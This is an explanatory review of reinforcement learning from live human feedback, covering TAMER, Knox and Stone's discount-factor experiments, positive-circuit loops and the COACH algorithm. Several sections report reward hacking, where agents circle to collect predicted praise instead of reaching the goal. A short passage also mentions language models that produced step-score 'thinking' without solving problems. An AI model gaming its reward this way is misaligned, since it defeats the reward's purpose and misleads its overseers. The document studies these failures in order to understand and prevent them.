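Knox and Stone called the trainer's foresight an assumption in 2008. In early 2009 Knox and colleagues listed it as the first of several conjectures that "have not been experimentally tested", and said that good results in Tetris seemed to support it. They also said they did not imagine trainers computing a discounted sum in their heads. Yet the same paper made the trainer's foresight part of TAMER's "key insight", and by 2012 the assumption had become a plain statement about what human trainers do. None of these papers compares the feedback people gave with the long-term value of the actions they were rating.

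Tetris is weak evidence that trainers consider the future, because they can train well there without forecasting anything. Holes make rows harder to clear later, but a trainer who just dislikes an untidy stack will also punish placements that leave them. Nexi's behaviours are even weaker evidence, since the right move is obvious and the only trainer had helped to design the system.

Mountain Car is a more persuasive example because the car must first back away from the hill to get up it. A trainer who rated each moment by whether the car was getting closer to the top would punish the moves it needs. People nevertheless trained TAMER agents to reach the top, so their feedback must have reflected more than immediate progress. However, each trainer had a practice run of 20 attempts in which to notice that rocking back and forth works, and could then have rewarded it as a known technique.

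TAMER's design assumes that trainers consider future consequences when they give feedback, and the success of TAMER agents is only indirect evidence for this assumption. Knox and Stone later tested it more directly by raising the agent's discount factor to see whether counting future feedback helped or hurt.

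## Why did agents that valued future feedback do worse?

TAMER's agents ignored future feedback, and the designers of other systems had already given it less weight. Knox and Stone collected the discount factors of earlier systems that learned from a watching person, and wrote to the researchers when a publication did not give one. They sorted the systems by whether their tasks were episodic or continuing. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches a goal or fails, and nothing that happens afterwards counts towards that attempt. A continuing task has no end, so feedback can keep accumulating.

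| System | Kind of task | γ |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | either (it makes no difference at γ = 0) | 0 |
| Cobot, the agent in an online community | continuing | 0.7 |
| Sophie, the kitchen robot | episodic | 0.75 |
| A robot trained with feedback alone | continuing | 0.75 |
| A robot trained by voice | episodic | 0.9 |
| A robot taught by imitation and feedback | continuing | 0.9 |
| A controller for a prosthesis | continuing | 0.99 |

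The system in the last row discounted future reward steeply despite its γ of 0.99, because its steps lasted 5 milliseconds. A reward one second away kept only 0.134 of its weight (0.99²⁰⁰). For a robot that moves every 0.8 seconds, the same rate of discounting would need a γ of about 0.2. Cobot acted only every few minutes, so its γ of 0.7 gave real weight to feedback many minutes away. The discount per second matters because there is a limit to how fast people press keys. With γ = 0.99 and 5-millisecond steps, a trainer may send only one or two more signals before later ones have almost no weight.

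Nobody had pointed out this trend before, and the designers had not explained it. Knox and Stone suspected that larger values of γ would have failed because of how people give feedback.

### How praise can keep an agent from its goal

Suppose an agent can follow a loop of n steps that brings it back to where it started. Let P be the feedback it predicts for one lap, with later steps discounted as usual. If it repeats the loop forever, the total is

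P + γⁿP + γ²ⁿP + … = P / (1 − γⁿ)

If P is positive, this total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In an episodic task, the total for the route to the goal stays finite because the feedback stops when the agent arrives. At γ = 1, any loop with a positive total is therefore worth more than reaching the goal, however much the trainer rewards the arrival. Knox and Stone (2012) named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

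An agent can also prefer looping to reaching the goal when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.99, a loop that yields an average reward of 0.5 per step is worth about 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If each key press counts as +1, the trainer would have to press the key dozens of times at the goal to match that.

Programmed rewards can cause the same problem. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that has to ride a bicycle to a distant place and earns extra reward for keeping its balance. If turning towards the destination risks a fall, the agent may earn the most reward by riding in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to extra rewards that do not equal the change in some score assigned to each state. Without discounting, changes in such a score add up to zero over a loop, because the agent ends in the state where it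 began.

A human trainer's praise and blame need not cancel out. Sophie's trainers gave more praise than blame, and Knox and Stone found the same pattern in their own records. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in Tetris or Mountain Car, 45 gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts of each. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

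### Two ways to make a loop pay

The earlier three-cell corridor shows where positive circuits come from. The trainers' numbers are still calculated with γ = 0.9, but the agent now adds up future feedback with γ = 0.99. The table compares the feedback it expects, starting from cell 1, for moving back and forth between cells 1 and 2 forever and for walking straight to the goal.

| What the trainer sends | Value of the loop | Value of reaching the goal |
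|---|---|---|
| Action value (Q) | 77 | 2.7 |
| Advantage (A) | −8.5 | 0 |
| Advantage plus 0.5 | 41 | 1.5 |
| Immediate reward plus 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 |
| +1 for a step right, nothing for a step left | 50 | 3.0 |

When the trainer sends action values, one lap earns 0.81 for the step right and 0.729 for the step left. The discounted total for the lap is 0.81 + 0.99 × 0.729, or about 1.53, and dividing by 1 − 0.99² gives about 77 for repeating the lap forever. The trainer isn't biased toward praise, and each value she sends is a correct forecast. But each value already includes the reward at the goal, so an agent that adds them up counts the same future reward again at every step and can keep doing so without ever reaching the goal.

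If the trainer sends the advantage, looping no longer benefits the agent, because it receives a reward of −0.171 each time it steps left from cell 2. This holds beyond the corridor. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) proves that an agent can use the exact advantages of an optimal policy as rewards and still behave optimally, whatever its γ. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible total from any state is therefore 0, so the agent can't gain later by choosing a worse action now.

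The result depends on that zero. If the trainer adds 0.5 to every signal, the advantages still rank the moves correctly, but the loop is worth 41 and the goal only 1.5. Knox and colleagues also ran 1,080 simulations on small grid worlds, using inexact, learned advantages. They compared an agent that took the action with the highest estimate with one that treated the estimates as rewards and added them up. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those, the sign of the most rewarding loop's total predicted which would do better. The sign matters because an agent that adds up its rewards will avoid ending the task if the total is positive and seek to end it if the total is negative.

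Double-counted foresight and positive bias are therefore separate causes of the same failure. The agent stays in the corridor forever if an unbiased trainer sends action values, which already include future reward, and also if a trainer adds 0.5 to the immediate reward without looking ahead.

The last row is probably closest to a real trainer, who praises steps in the right direction and gives no feedback on mistakes. If she also sent −1 for each step left, the loop's value would be only about 0.5 and the agent would go to the goal. Ignoring mistakes can be as harmful as undeserved praise, because the agent can undo a good step without penalty and then earn praise for repeating it.

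Language models trained on scores for individual steps can fail in a similar way. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding up the scores led models to produce "thinking" steps without solving the problem. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that kept gathering evidence but often stopped before finishing.

### The same feedback at fifteen discount factors

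Knox and Stone first tested their idea on existing feedback from 19 people who had trained TAMER agents in Mountain Car. They built a fixed model of each person's feedback and used it as the reward for a new agent, which learned by trial and error and planned up to three steps ahead. They did this for 15 values of γ from 0 to 1. Each agent made 4,000 attempts, and an attempt ended after 400 steps if the car had not reached the top. Knox and Stone measured each agent's performance over its last 500 attempts.

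At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible result, as the car never reached the top in those final attempts. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 models had the same result. Many of the agents at γ = 1 drove well for a while before their performance collapsed. Knox and Stone watched five of them, and each one repeated roughly the same circuit until time ran out.

The agents did learn from the feedback. For each of the 19 models, the agent collected more predicted human approval per attempt at γ = 1 than at γ = 0. As γ rose, predicted approval increased and driving got worse, often in step. Poole and Lee describe this as reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

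Because the models of human feedback were fixed, only γ changed between runs. But this also made the comparison somewhat unfair, because the 19 people had been training myopic agents, and Knox and Stone strongly suspected that trainers adjust their feedback to the agent they are training. Someone who saw a car driving in circles would presumably stop praising it, but a fixed model of her earlier feedback can't adjust in this way.

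### Letting trainers respond

To address this, Knox and Stone ran an experiment in which people trained agents that were already using the discount factor under test. They recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The trainers had to teach a simulated frog robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each trainer first steered the robot to the water three times and then had a practice session. In the real session, trainers could only press one key for reward and another for punishment, several times in quick succession to send a stronger signal.

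The robot used an algorithm that Knox and Stone later named VI-TAMER. It learns a model of the trainer's feedback as TAMER does, but chooses its moves by value iteration, a standard planning method that repeatedly updates the value of every state:

V(s) ← max over a of [R̂_H(s, a) + γV(s′)]

The agent then takes the action for which the expression in brackets is largest. It went through all 30 cells about 40 times during each 0.8-second step, so its behaviour caught up with any change in the feedback model within a few steps. If a far-sighted agent failed, Knox and Stone could attribute the failure to the quantity it was maximising, because it was maximising that quantity almost perfectly.

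The 42 trainers were assigned at random to a γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1, with seven to ten people in each group. A session ended when the robot had reached the water five times or taken 300 steps (about four minutes). Success fell steadily as γ rose. More robots reached the water all five times with γ = 0 than with γ = 1, and the difference was clear (p = 0.0006). The difference between γ = 0 and γ = 0.9 was smaller but still significant (p = 0.0325). Between γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 it was not significant (p = 0.44), although with 18 people in those two groups the test could have missed a moderate difference.

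The balance of praise and punishment suggests that positive circuits were the reason, because it would otherwise be odd for the least successful robots to have the most approving trainers. Within each group, every robot that never reached the water had received a higher ratio of positive to negative feedback than every robot that did. The highest ratio at which a robot still reached the water also fell as γ rose.

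Because the maze has a limited number of cells, Knox and Stone could also search each trainer's feedback model for loops with positive total feedback. They found at least one in 35 of the 42 models. The other seven came from trainers who gave much more punishment than praise, and none of those trainers was in the γ = 0 group. Every trainer in that group had therefore created a positive loop, but these loops did the robots no harm because an agent with γ = 0 considers only immediate feedback, not the total around a loop.

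Trainers adapted to higher values of γ by punishing more. At γ = 0, all ten gave more praise than punishment, but at γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 most gave more punishment than praise. One trainer in the γ = 0.9 group complained that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. Some of this shift may just be a response to worse behaviour, since a robot that circles gives people more to punish. The shift was usually too small to solve the problem, and half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still left a positive circuit somewhere in the maze.

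A trainer could remove every positive circuit by giving only punishment, which makes the agent hurry to end the attempt. Knox and Stone did not want to rely on this because it works only if every possible ending is good, and it prevents the trainer from telling the agent which endings she wants.

### Making the goal lead somewhere

An agent that finishes an episodic task loses all the praise it could have received by carrying on. Knox and Stone's *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (2013) removed this loss by turning the maze into a continuing task. The robot still went back to the start when it reached the water, so the trainer saw the same maze as before, but the algorithm now treated the return as one more move, with future feedback still to come.

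Making the task continuing fully removes the effect of a constant positive bias on how policies rank. If a trainer adds the same positive amount, c, to every signal, every policy in a continuing task gains c / (1 − γ), so the ranking stays the same. In an episodic task, a policy that finishes after T steps gains only c(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γ), so slower policies gain more, and one that never finishes gains the most. In the continuing version of the corridor, with 0.5 added to each advantage, repeatedly passing through the goal is worth 50, more than the loop's 41.

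Sending the agent back to the start after it reaches the goal is less reliable when the trainer's feedback already includes future value and the agent counts that value again. It works in the three-cell corridor when the trainer sends action values, because repeated trips through the goal are worth 90 and the best loop, between cells 2 and 3, is worth only 85. But in a five-cell corridor, an agent in the last cell values a loop beside the goal at about 85 and repeated trips through the goal at about 82, so it prefers the loop. Moves near the start have lower action values than moves near the goal, so an agent that adds up these values has less reason to return to the start.

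The experiment had 107 trainers, with 20 to 23 in each group. The results were very different from those in the episodic maze, with the robots doing about equally well at every γ below 1. The highest success rate was at γ = 0.99, where 19 of 23 robots reached the water five times within 300 steps, compared with 14 of 20 at γ = 0.9 and 12 of 23 at γ = 1. The gap between γ = 0.99 and γ = 1 was only marginally significant (p = 0.057), and no other pair of groups differed significantly. The experiment therefore shows that looking far ahead need not make an agent worse at reaching the goal, though not that it makes the agent better. Knox and Stone describe the result as the first successful training of a far-sighted agent with live human feedback.

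The link between praise and failure also disappeared. In the three groups with γ of 0.9 or less, more successful robots now tended to have more approving trainers, as one would expect if trainers praise good behaviour.

### What the far-sighted agents had learned

In one of two further tests, Knox and Stone took the robots that had learned to reach the water and started each one from ten cells off the usual route, some of which it might never have visited. Of the 19 successful robots with γ = 0.99, 18 reached the water from all ten cells within 100 steps. Robots with a lower γ reached it less often. Some of this difference could come from training, since robots with different discount factors may have visited these cells more or less often while being trained.

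The other test put an obstacle two cells from the water, blocking the usual route. Nine of the 19 robots with γ = 0.99 found another way within 100 steps. One of 14 did so at γ = 0.9, one of 12 at γ = 1, and none at γ = 0 or γ = 0.7. A fully myopic robot, like Nexi with a chair in its way, cannot plan a detour.

Knox and Stone conclude that agents trained with a higher γ learned about the goal as well as the route, which is the advantage they had expected from far-sighted learning.

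It is less clear that the trainers had communicated the goal. In a continuing task, reaching the water returns the robot to the start, where it can earn praise for the familiar moves again, so a far-sighted robot would have a reason to look for a detour even if its trainer had only praised moves along the usual route. In that case, the planner would have worked out the water's importance from the maze layout and the rule that sends the robot back. The result is just as useful for a designer, but it is weak evidence about whether people's feedback describes goals or routes.

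### When the agent can't plan everywhere

VI-TAMER could update the value of every cell many times a second because there were only 30. In a large task, an agent has to concentrate its updates on states it might soon reach. To test the effect of this restriction, Knox and Stone built a version that planned by simulating 40-step paths from the robot's current position, and ran it at γ = 0.99.

The new planner did much worse, even in the continuing maze. The typical robot took 250 steps to find the water for the first time, compared with 70 for the original planner, and far fewer robots reached it ten times (p = 0.0001). Knox and Stone think positive feedback again caused the problem. All values start at zero, so praise gives the cells the robot has already visited higher values than the ones it has not. The robot stays nearby and plans more paths through the same cells, which makes it favor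 them even more. The trainer can't rate moves near the water until the robot makes them.

Results in Mountain Car were similar. Knox and Stone made it a continuing task and ran the 19 fixed feedback models again, with a learner that also concentrates on nearby states. The change improved performance at every γ of 0.3 or more, but performance was still poor above 0.9. Agents did best on average at γ = 0.7, where they took about eight fewer steps per attempt than at γ = 0, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

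One remedy is to demonstrate the task to the robot before training. Li, Gomez and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration*, using a maze with the same number of cells and an equally long shortest route. A single demonstration reduced the feedback the robot needed at each of four discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The only trainer was one of the researchers, so the results may not apply to ordinary users. Contrary to the usual positive bias, between 75% and 82% of this trainer's feedback was negative without a demonstration, even at γ = 0. Positive bias may therefore be a habit of people who don't know how the learner works rather than a fixed feature of human teaching.

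Knox and Stone's last experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water was. Falling in ended the attempt in the episodic version and sent the robot back to the start in the continuing version. Constant punishment no longer worked in the episodic maze, because the quickest way to end the attempt was to jump into the pit. With the original planner and γ = 0.99, the robot again did far better in the continuing version than in the episodic one (p < 0.0001 for reaching the water ten times).

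In the episodic maze with the pit, robots that planned only from their current position reached the water ten times more often than robots with the better planner (p = 0.037). Knox and Stone suggest that the weaker planners were less likely to find the positive circuits. If so, this is good evidence for their general explanation, because improving the planner should not make a robot worse at its task unless the robot is planning for the wrong thing.

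They recommend either myopic learning or treating the task as continuing, and prefer myopic learning for current applications because most real tasks are too large for an agent to plan everywhere.

### What this says about foresight

Positive bias is enough to explain why high values of γ failed in the episodic tasks, where myopic agents did better, and the ratios of praise to punishment suggest that it played a large part. The corridor trainer who adds 0.5 to the immediate reward doesn't look ahead at all, yet a far-sighted agent still never reaches her goal. The failure of the far-sighted agents is therefore not evidence that the trainers had already taken the future into account.

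The success of the myopic agents is better evidence. A robot with γ = 0 can learn a 19-move route only if the feedback favours the right move at nearly every point, including those far from the water. As in the corridor, a trainer who sent only the immediate reward could not have taught it the whole route. In simulations on a grid of 100 cells in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021), TAMER did badly with a trainer who sent only the task's immediate reward, while Q-learning did better. As in Mountain Car, rewarding visible progress would not always work either, because the goal in Li and colleagues' maze is right next to the start, on the other side of a wall.

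The trainers must therefore have used some knowledge of where moves led. But they had just steered the robot to the water three times, so they could have approved of moves that followed the route they remembered. Knox and Stone say that trainers' accounts support this kind of strategy, in which people reward moves they would have made and punish others. As in the corridor, trainers can do this without estimating each move's value.

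The continuing maze gives another reason to doubt that trainers send anything like literal action values. If they did, and kept those values fixed whatever the robot did, a robot with γ = 0.99 should have preferred to stay near the water, like the agent in the five-cell corridor. Instead, most of the robots went through the goal repeatedly. Feedback that ranks the moves correctly but has some praise added to every signal would explain both sets of results, because it misleads a far-sighted agent in an episodic task and does no harm in a continuing one. Feedback that only tells the agent whether a move was right would also explain them. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, in which people's feedback fitted a model of comments on actions better than a model of rewards for the learner to maximise. If trainers think of their signals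 as comments, there is no reason to expect the sum of those signals to be meaningful.

Trainers adapt to the agent, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to other learners. The maze experiment dealt with the worst of this problem in Mountain Car by letting people respond to the agent they were actually training, and high discount factors still failed. But the sessions lasted only a few minutes, and trainers with more practice might have learned to punish enough to remove the circuits. Adaptation may also have helped the myopic agents. A person who trains a robot with γ = 0 can see that each signal affects only the move she has just rated. This may encourage her to judge every move separately, so the foresight in her feedback could be partly a response to the robot's myopia.

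## Does feedback depend on what the agent already does?

TAMER treats each signal as a label for an action, which works best if the same action in the same situation always earns about the same feedback. The decline in feedback from Cobot's users gave some reason to doubt this consistency, but the users may just have been bored. MacGlashan and colleagues controlled for boredom by having people judge an identical step after equally long training sessions in which only the agent's earlier behaviour differed.

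### One step, three histories

MacGlashan and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog on a small grid. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing any green cells. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green. An "alright" dog avoided the green but took a longer route than necessary, and a "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided it. The researchers showed participants examples of all three and told them which kind they were getting.

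After every step, the participant responded with a slider that started in the middle, at "Do Nothing". Praise and treats were on one side, and scolding and a mild electric shock on the other. Responses ran from −50 to 50.

Each dog walked to the goal three times from the same cell, following a fixed script regardless of feedback. On the first two walks it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk every dog took the alright route, which began with a step to the left. The experiment compared the groups' feedback on that step.

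| Group | First two walks | Mean feedback | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Steady | alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Degrading | good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

On average, people rewarded the step if the dog had been behaving worse before it and punished the step if the dog had been behaving as well or better. Feedback in the improving group differed significantly from feedback in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), but only just from zero (p < 0.05, one-sided). The steady and degrading groups did not differ significantly from each other.

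The two published versions of the paper give the same figures under different group names, and neither gives the number of participants. The averages, spreads and test results suggest perhaps 15 to 30 people per group. People in the same group did not all react the same way. About half of the improving group gave the step 24 or more, so the other half must have averaged slightly below zero for the mean to be 9.8.

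Participants were also told the dog's habits at the start, whereas trainers normally have to work out an agent's habits by watching it. The labels may have led participants to judge the dog against its reputation.

People seem to be fairly good at judging what an agent can already do. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), 37 people trained a virtual dog over eight "game days" and rated it after each one. Their ratings of its ability followed its true ability very closely (an average correlation of 0.95). Their ratings of its improvement since the day before were less accurate (0.44), although an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, reported 0.85.

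### Three training strategies

MacGlashan and colleagues connect their result to three strategies from behaviour analysis, a field of psychology that studies how rewards and punishments change behaviour.

*Diminishing returns* means rewarding a good action less as the learner makes it a habit, so the trainer has less to do over time and never has to declare that training is over. *Differential feedback* means scaling the signal to the size of the improvement or lapse, which shows the learner what matters most. *Policy shaping* means rewarding an imperfect action while it is still an improvement, then punishing it once the learner has improved that far. For example, someone training a badly behaved dog would praise it for taking a long route until it did so reliably, then scold it for not taking a shorter one. The dog would always have a way to improve, even if it was unlikely to find the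 best route by chance.

Professional trainers learn these strategies, and the experiment suggests that ordinary people use something like policy shaping without being taught. But the switch from reward to punishment appeared as a difference between groups, so the experiment does not show that one person makes it while training one dog. The sessions were also too short to reveal diminishing returns.

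Policy shaping does not fit TAMER well because TAMER would store the early praise and the later scolding as conflicting labels for the same action. A signal equal to the advantage would follow all three strategies automatically, which is much of the reason it is appealing as a model of human feedback.

### Does feedback fade as the agent improves?

Longer experiments give better evidence of diminishing returns. In Ho and colleagues' task, a dog had to follow a path to a house without stepping into the garden. Its behavior was scripted to improve over the first five days and to be free of mistakes on days 6 and 7. Rewards for correct steps fell between days 3 and 8 but stayed positive. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* suggests that some people were trying to "wean" the dog off rewards.

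To find out whether the rewards would eventually disappear, Ho and colleagues ran a longer version with 41 people, in which the dog performed perfectly for seven straight days. On a scale from −1 to 1, rewards for correct steps before the final one fell by about 0.05 a day. On day 12 they were still about 0.43, just below the point on the slider marked "Good dog!". At that rate they would have taken another nine days to reach zero.

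MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that tired trainers could produce the same decline. Ho and colleagues' participants had to respond to every step, but the slider started at "doing nothing", so a tired one could have left it there.

The feedback on day 12 counts against this explanation. The dog took three correct steps that day, then cut through the garden and returned to the start. Feedback on the six steps totaled only 0.19 on average. The three correct steps contributed about 1.3, so the other three must have received about −1.1 in total. People who had lost interest would not have punished the dog so firmly, unless the surprise of seeing a well-trained dog walk into the garden had revived their attention.

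MacGlashan and colleagues also cite *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) as evidence that feedback tapers, but this study offers little support. Knox and colleagues plotted how often people gave feedback while training TAMER agents in Tetris, but did not report testing whether it became less frequent. People who knew they were teaching gave feedback about as often as those who thought they were critiquing a recording, although some of the researchers had predicted that the first group would cut back sharply once the agent played reasonably well.

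In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues programmed some agents to choose worse moves whenever their trainers' feedback became less frequent. Across all trainers, this did not significantly change how often they gave feedback. Among trainers whose agents had learned to play well, the misbehaving agents received slightly more feedback than agents that always chose the move they rated highest (p < 0.1, with 10 and 16 people in the two groups), as one would expect if a competent agent's lapses attract attention. But a trainer might correct a bad move whatever the agent had done before, so the result is weak evidence about whether feedback depends on the agent's policy.

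Trainers don't always taper their feedback either, and Sophie's trainers in the kitchen game didn't. A fall in feedback is therefore weaker evidence that feedback depends on the agent's policy than the change of sign in the virtual-dog experiment, where all three groups had been training for the same length of time.

### Does the feedback match the advantage?

Suppose the bad route is worth 2 points, the alright route 6 and the good route 7. If we treat the first step as a choice of route, taking the alright route gains the bad dog 4 points, changes nothing for the alright dog and loses the good dog 1 point. Whatever the exact values, an advantage signal should be positive in the improving group, near zero in the steady group and negative in the degrading group.

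The steady group does not fit. The advantage of the step should have been about zero, but the group's feedback was clearly below zero (p < 0.01). Its mean was also the lowest of the three groups, though the order of the steady and degrading groups may be due to chance.

Ho and colleagues' perfect dog shows the opposite mismatch. It too was repeating its usual behavior, so its correct steps had an advantage of about zero, yet people kept rewarding them. Together, the two experiments suggest that people judge an action partly by whether it is correct and partly by whether it is better than before. On this account, a dog that keeps doing the right thing earns praise, one that keeps making the same mistake earns punishment, and one that replaces a bad mistake with a smaller one may earn praise for improving.

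The advantage formula could still explain this result if trainers compared the dog's behavior with what they expected. People in the steady group had already had two chances to correct the dog's route, so they may have expected a better third walk and been disappointed by another alright one. This is plausible, but if the baseline can be whatever the trainer hoped for, the formula could fit almost any result. Testing this explanation would require asking trainers before each step what they expect.

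The virtual-dog experiment supports the claim that the same action can earn praise or punishment depending on what the agent did before. It doesn't establish the stronger claim, used in some later work, that feedback equals the advantage on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), for example, builds on the idea that human feedback can serve as an "unbiased estimate of the advantage function".

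Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment directly, but researchers have studied related questions. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines how a robot's competence affects the corrections people give it. *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024) examines whether errors change how detailed people's feedback is and how long they spend teaching.

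The robot's history seems to have mattered less in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In this experiment, 36 people scored a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set, a game of finding three cards that fit together under certain rules. Two features of each attempt predicted the scores well: how many cards from the solution it included, and on how many dimensions, such as colour and shape, it satisfied the rules. A separate model for each person explained, on average, 84% of the variation in that person's scores without using the robot's earlier attempts. This doesn't cleanly rule out an effect of history, because the attempts improved in at least one of these features on most boards, so the features also partly track the robot's progress. Participants also knew that the robot would not learn during the session, which may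 have encouraged them to grade each attempt on its own merits.

Georgiou and colleagues also found that people disagreed about what deserved partial credit. Nine considered only the cards, seven considered only the rules, and 20 considered both. If dog trainers vary as much, averages from small groups only roughly indicate how any one trainer gives feedback.

### Did judging the step take foresight?

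The step to the left did not reach the goal or touch the green, so a trainer who considered only its immediate result would have had no reason to reward or punish it. Trainers both rewarded and punished it, which suggests they were thinking about where it led.

Praise from the improving group seems to be the clearest sign of this. Stepping left would have gained a bad dog nothing if it then walked through the green anyway, so the praise makes sense if people expected the dog to continue along the better route. But they may have had a simpler reason. If the bad dog usually stepped onto the green straight away, as "straight through" suggests, a step onto a plain cell was already an improvement, and a trainer who compared only immediate results would have praised it too.

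The punishment in the other two groups is harder to explain unless people knew something about what came next. Alright dogs and good dogs both began by stepping onto a plain cell, so their immediate results were the same. People could object to the step only if they knew it began a detour.

They did not have to predict the detour, however. Everyone had seen an example of the alright route before training, and the steady group had then watched the dog take it twice. They could have recognised the step as the start of a route they already considered too long, much as the maze trainers could have approved of moves along a route they remembered. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar map, where people could work out the consequences of a step but had never seen them.

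## How does COACH learn from feedback as an advantage signal?

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, for trainers whose feedback on an action changes as the agent improves. A COACH agent uses each feedback signal to make its recent actions more or less likely, without keeping an estimate of what each action is worth.

### Adjusting a policy directly

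Q-learning and TAMER estimate how good each action is, and the agent then picks the action with the highest estimate. A tiny change in one estimate can therefore switch the agent to a different action. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, studied an alternative in which the policy is itself a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written θ. Small changes to the parameters then change the agent's behaviour only slightly. One common formula gives each action in each state a preference, θ(s, a), and turns the preferences into probabilities:

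π(a|s) = exp θ(s, a) / (the sum of exp θ(s, b) over all actions b)

Let ρ be the return the agent can expect from the start of the task. Its gradient, ∇ρ, is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises ρ fastest. According to the policy-gradient theorem,

∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a)

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits discounted, and ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that makes action a more likely there. Changing the policy also changes which states the agent visits, and this effect would be hard to measure. Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient contains no term for it, so the agent can estimate the gradient from its own experience.

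Two details of the theorem matter for COACH. An agent that learns from its own actions takes its most probable actions most often, and dividing by π(a|s) corrects for this. We can also subtract any number v(s) from the action values, as long as it is the same for every action in the state. The action probabilities in a state add up to 1, so their changes add up to 0 and v(s) cancels out of the average update, though the choice of v(s) can still make individual updates much noisier. Subtracting the state value, V(s), leaves the advantage.

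### Putting the trainer in the critic's place

An actor-critic algorithm has two parts. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned estimate of V. After each step, the critic calculates how much better things went than it had predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

If V is accurate, the average of δ for an action is exactly that action's advantage. COACH has no critic and uses the trainer's feedback, f, in place of δ:

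Δθ = α f ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* puts COACH in a different class from TAMER because COACH applies feedback to the gradient instead of summing it as a reward.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that this update converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

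The trainer may therefore send action values or advantages, provided she works them out for the agent's current policy.

In the corridor, suppose the agent is equally likely to go left or right from cell 1. It goes right, and the trainer sends +1. For a policy built from preferences, ∇π/π is 1 − π(a|s) for the action a that was taken and −π(b|s) for every other action b. With α = 0.1, the preference for right rises by 0.05, the preference for left falls by 0.05, and the probability of going right increases from 50% to 52.5%. A signal of −1 would do the opposite. Silence would change nothing, so COACH avoids Cobot's problem with satisfied users.

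If the agent goes right 90% of the time and the trainer sends +1 for every action, each step to the right raises the preference for right by 0.01, and each step to the left lowers it by 0.09. Over ten typical steps, nine right and one left, the changes cancel. The positive bias that kept far-sighted robots circling the maze therefore has no effect on average, as long as the trainer adds the same amount of praise to every action in a state. The bias still adds noise, and in a short session an agent could come to favor whichever action it tried first.

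MacGlashan and colleagues observe that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner and read its policy to send exact advantages. In practice, she estimates the policy by watching the agent, and she has only a few buttons for giving feedback. But the agent can improve without exact numbers. Baxter, Bartlett and Weaver (2011), in *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation*, point out that a small update improves performance if its direction is within 90 degrees of the true gradient. If the policy has a separate preference for each action in each state, feedback with the correct sign for every advantage is enough to meet this condition on average. Such feedback would push the agent towards better behaviour, although the convergence proof does not cover it.

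### Praising an action, then punishing it

MacGlashan and colleagues show how the advantage produces policy shaping with an example in which the agent behaves optimally in every state except one, where it has three actions. Suppose those actions have values of 1, 2 and 3. Their advantages depend on which action the agent usually takes there.

| What the agent does in this state | V | Advantage of the worst action | Advantage of the middle action | Advantage of the best action |
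|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always takes the worst action | 1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Takes each action equally often | 2 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Almost always takes the best action | 3 | −2 | −1 | 0 |

The feedback for the middle action shows policy shaping, because it is +1 while the agent usually takes the worst action and −1 once it usually takes the best. The first row shows differential feedback, because the best action gets twice as much as the middle one. Feedback for the best action then falls from +2 to 0 as the agent adopts it, which shows diminishing returns.

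The first row also shows a weakness. A trainer who sent exact advantages would send nothing while the agent repeated its worst action, so the agent could improve only if it sometimes tried something else. Negative feedback would hardly help. If the agent takes the worst action 99% of the time, a signal of −1 lowers its preference for that action by only 0.001, compared with 0.05 for an agent undecided between two actions. COACH therefore responds slowly when the agent has settled on a bad action, and its later versions needed changes to deal with this.

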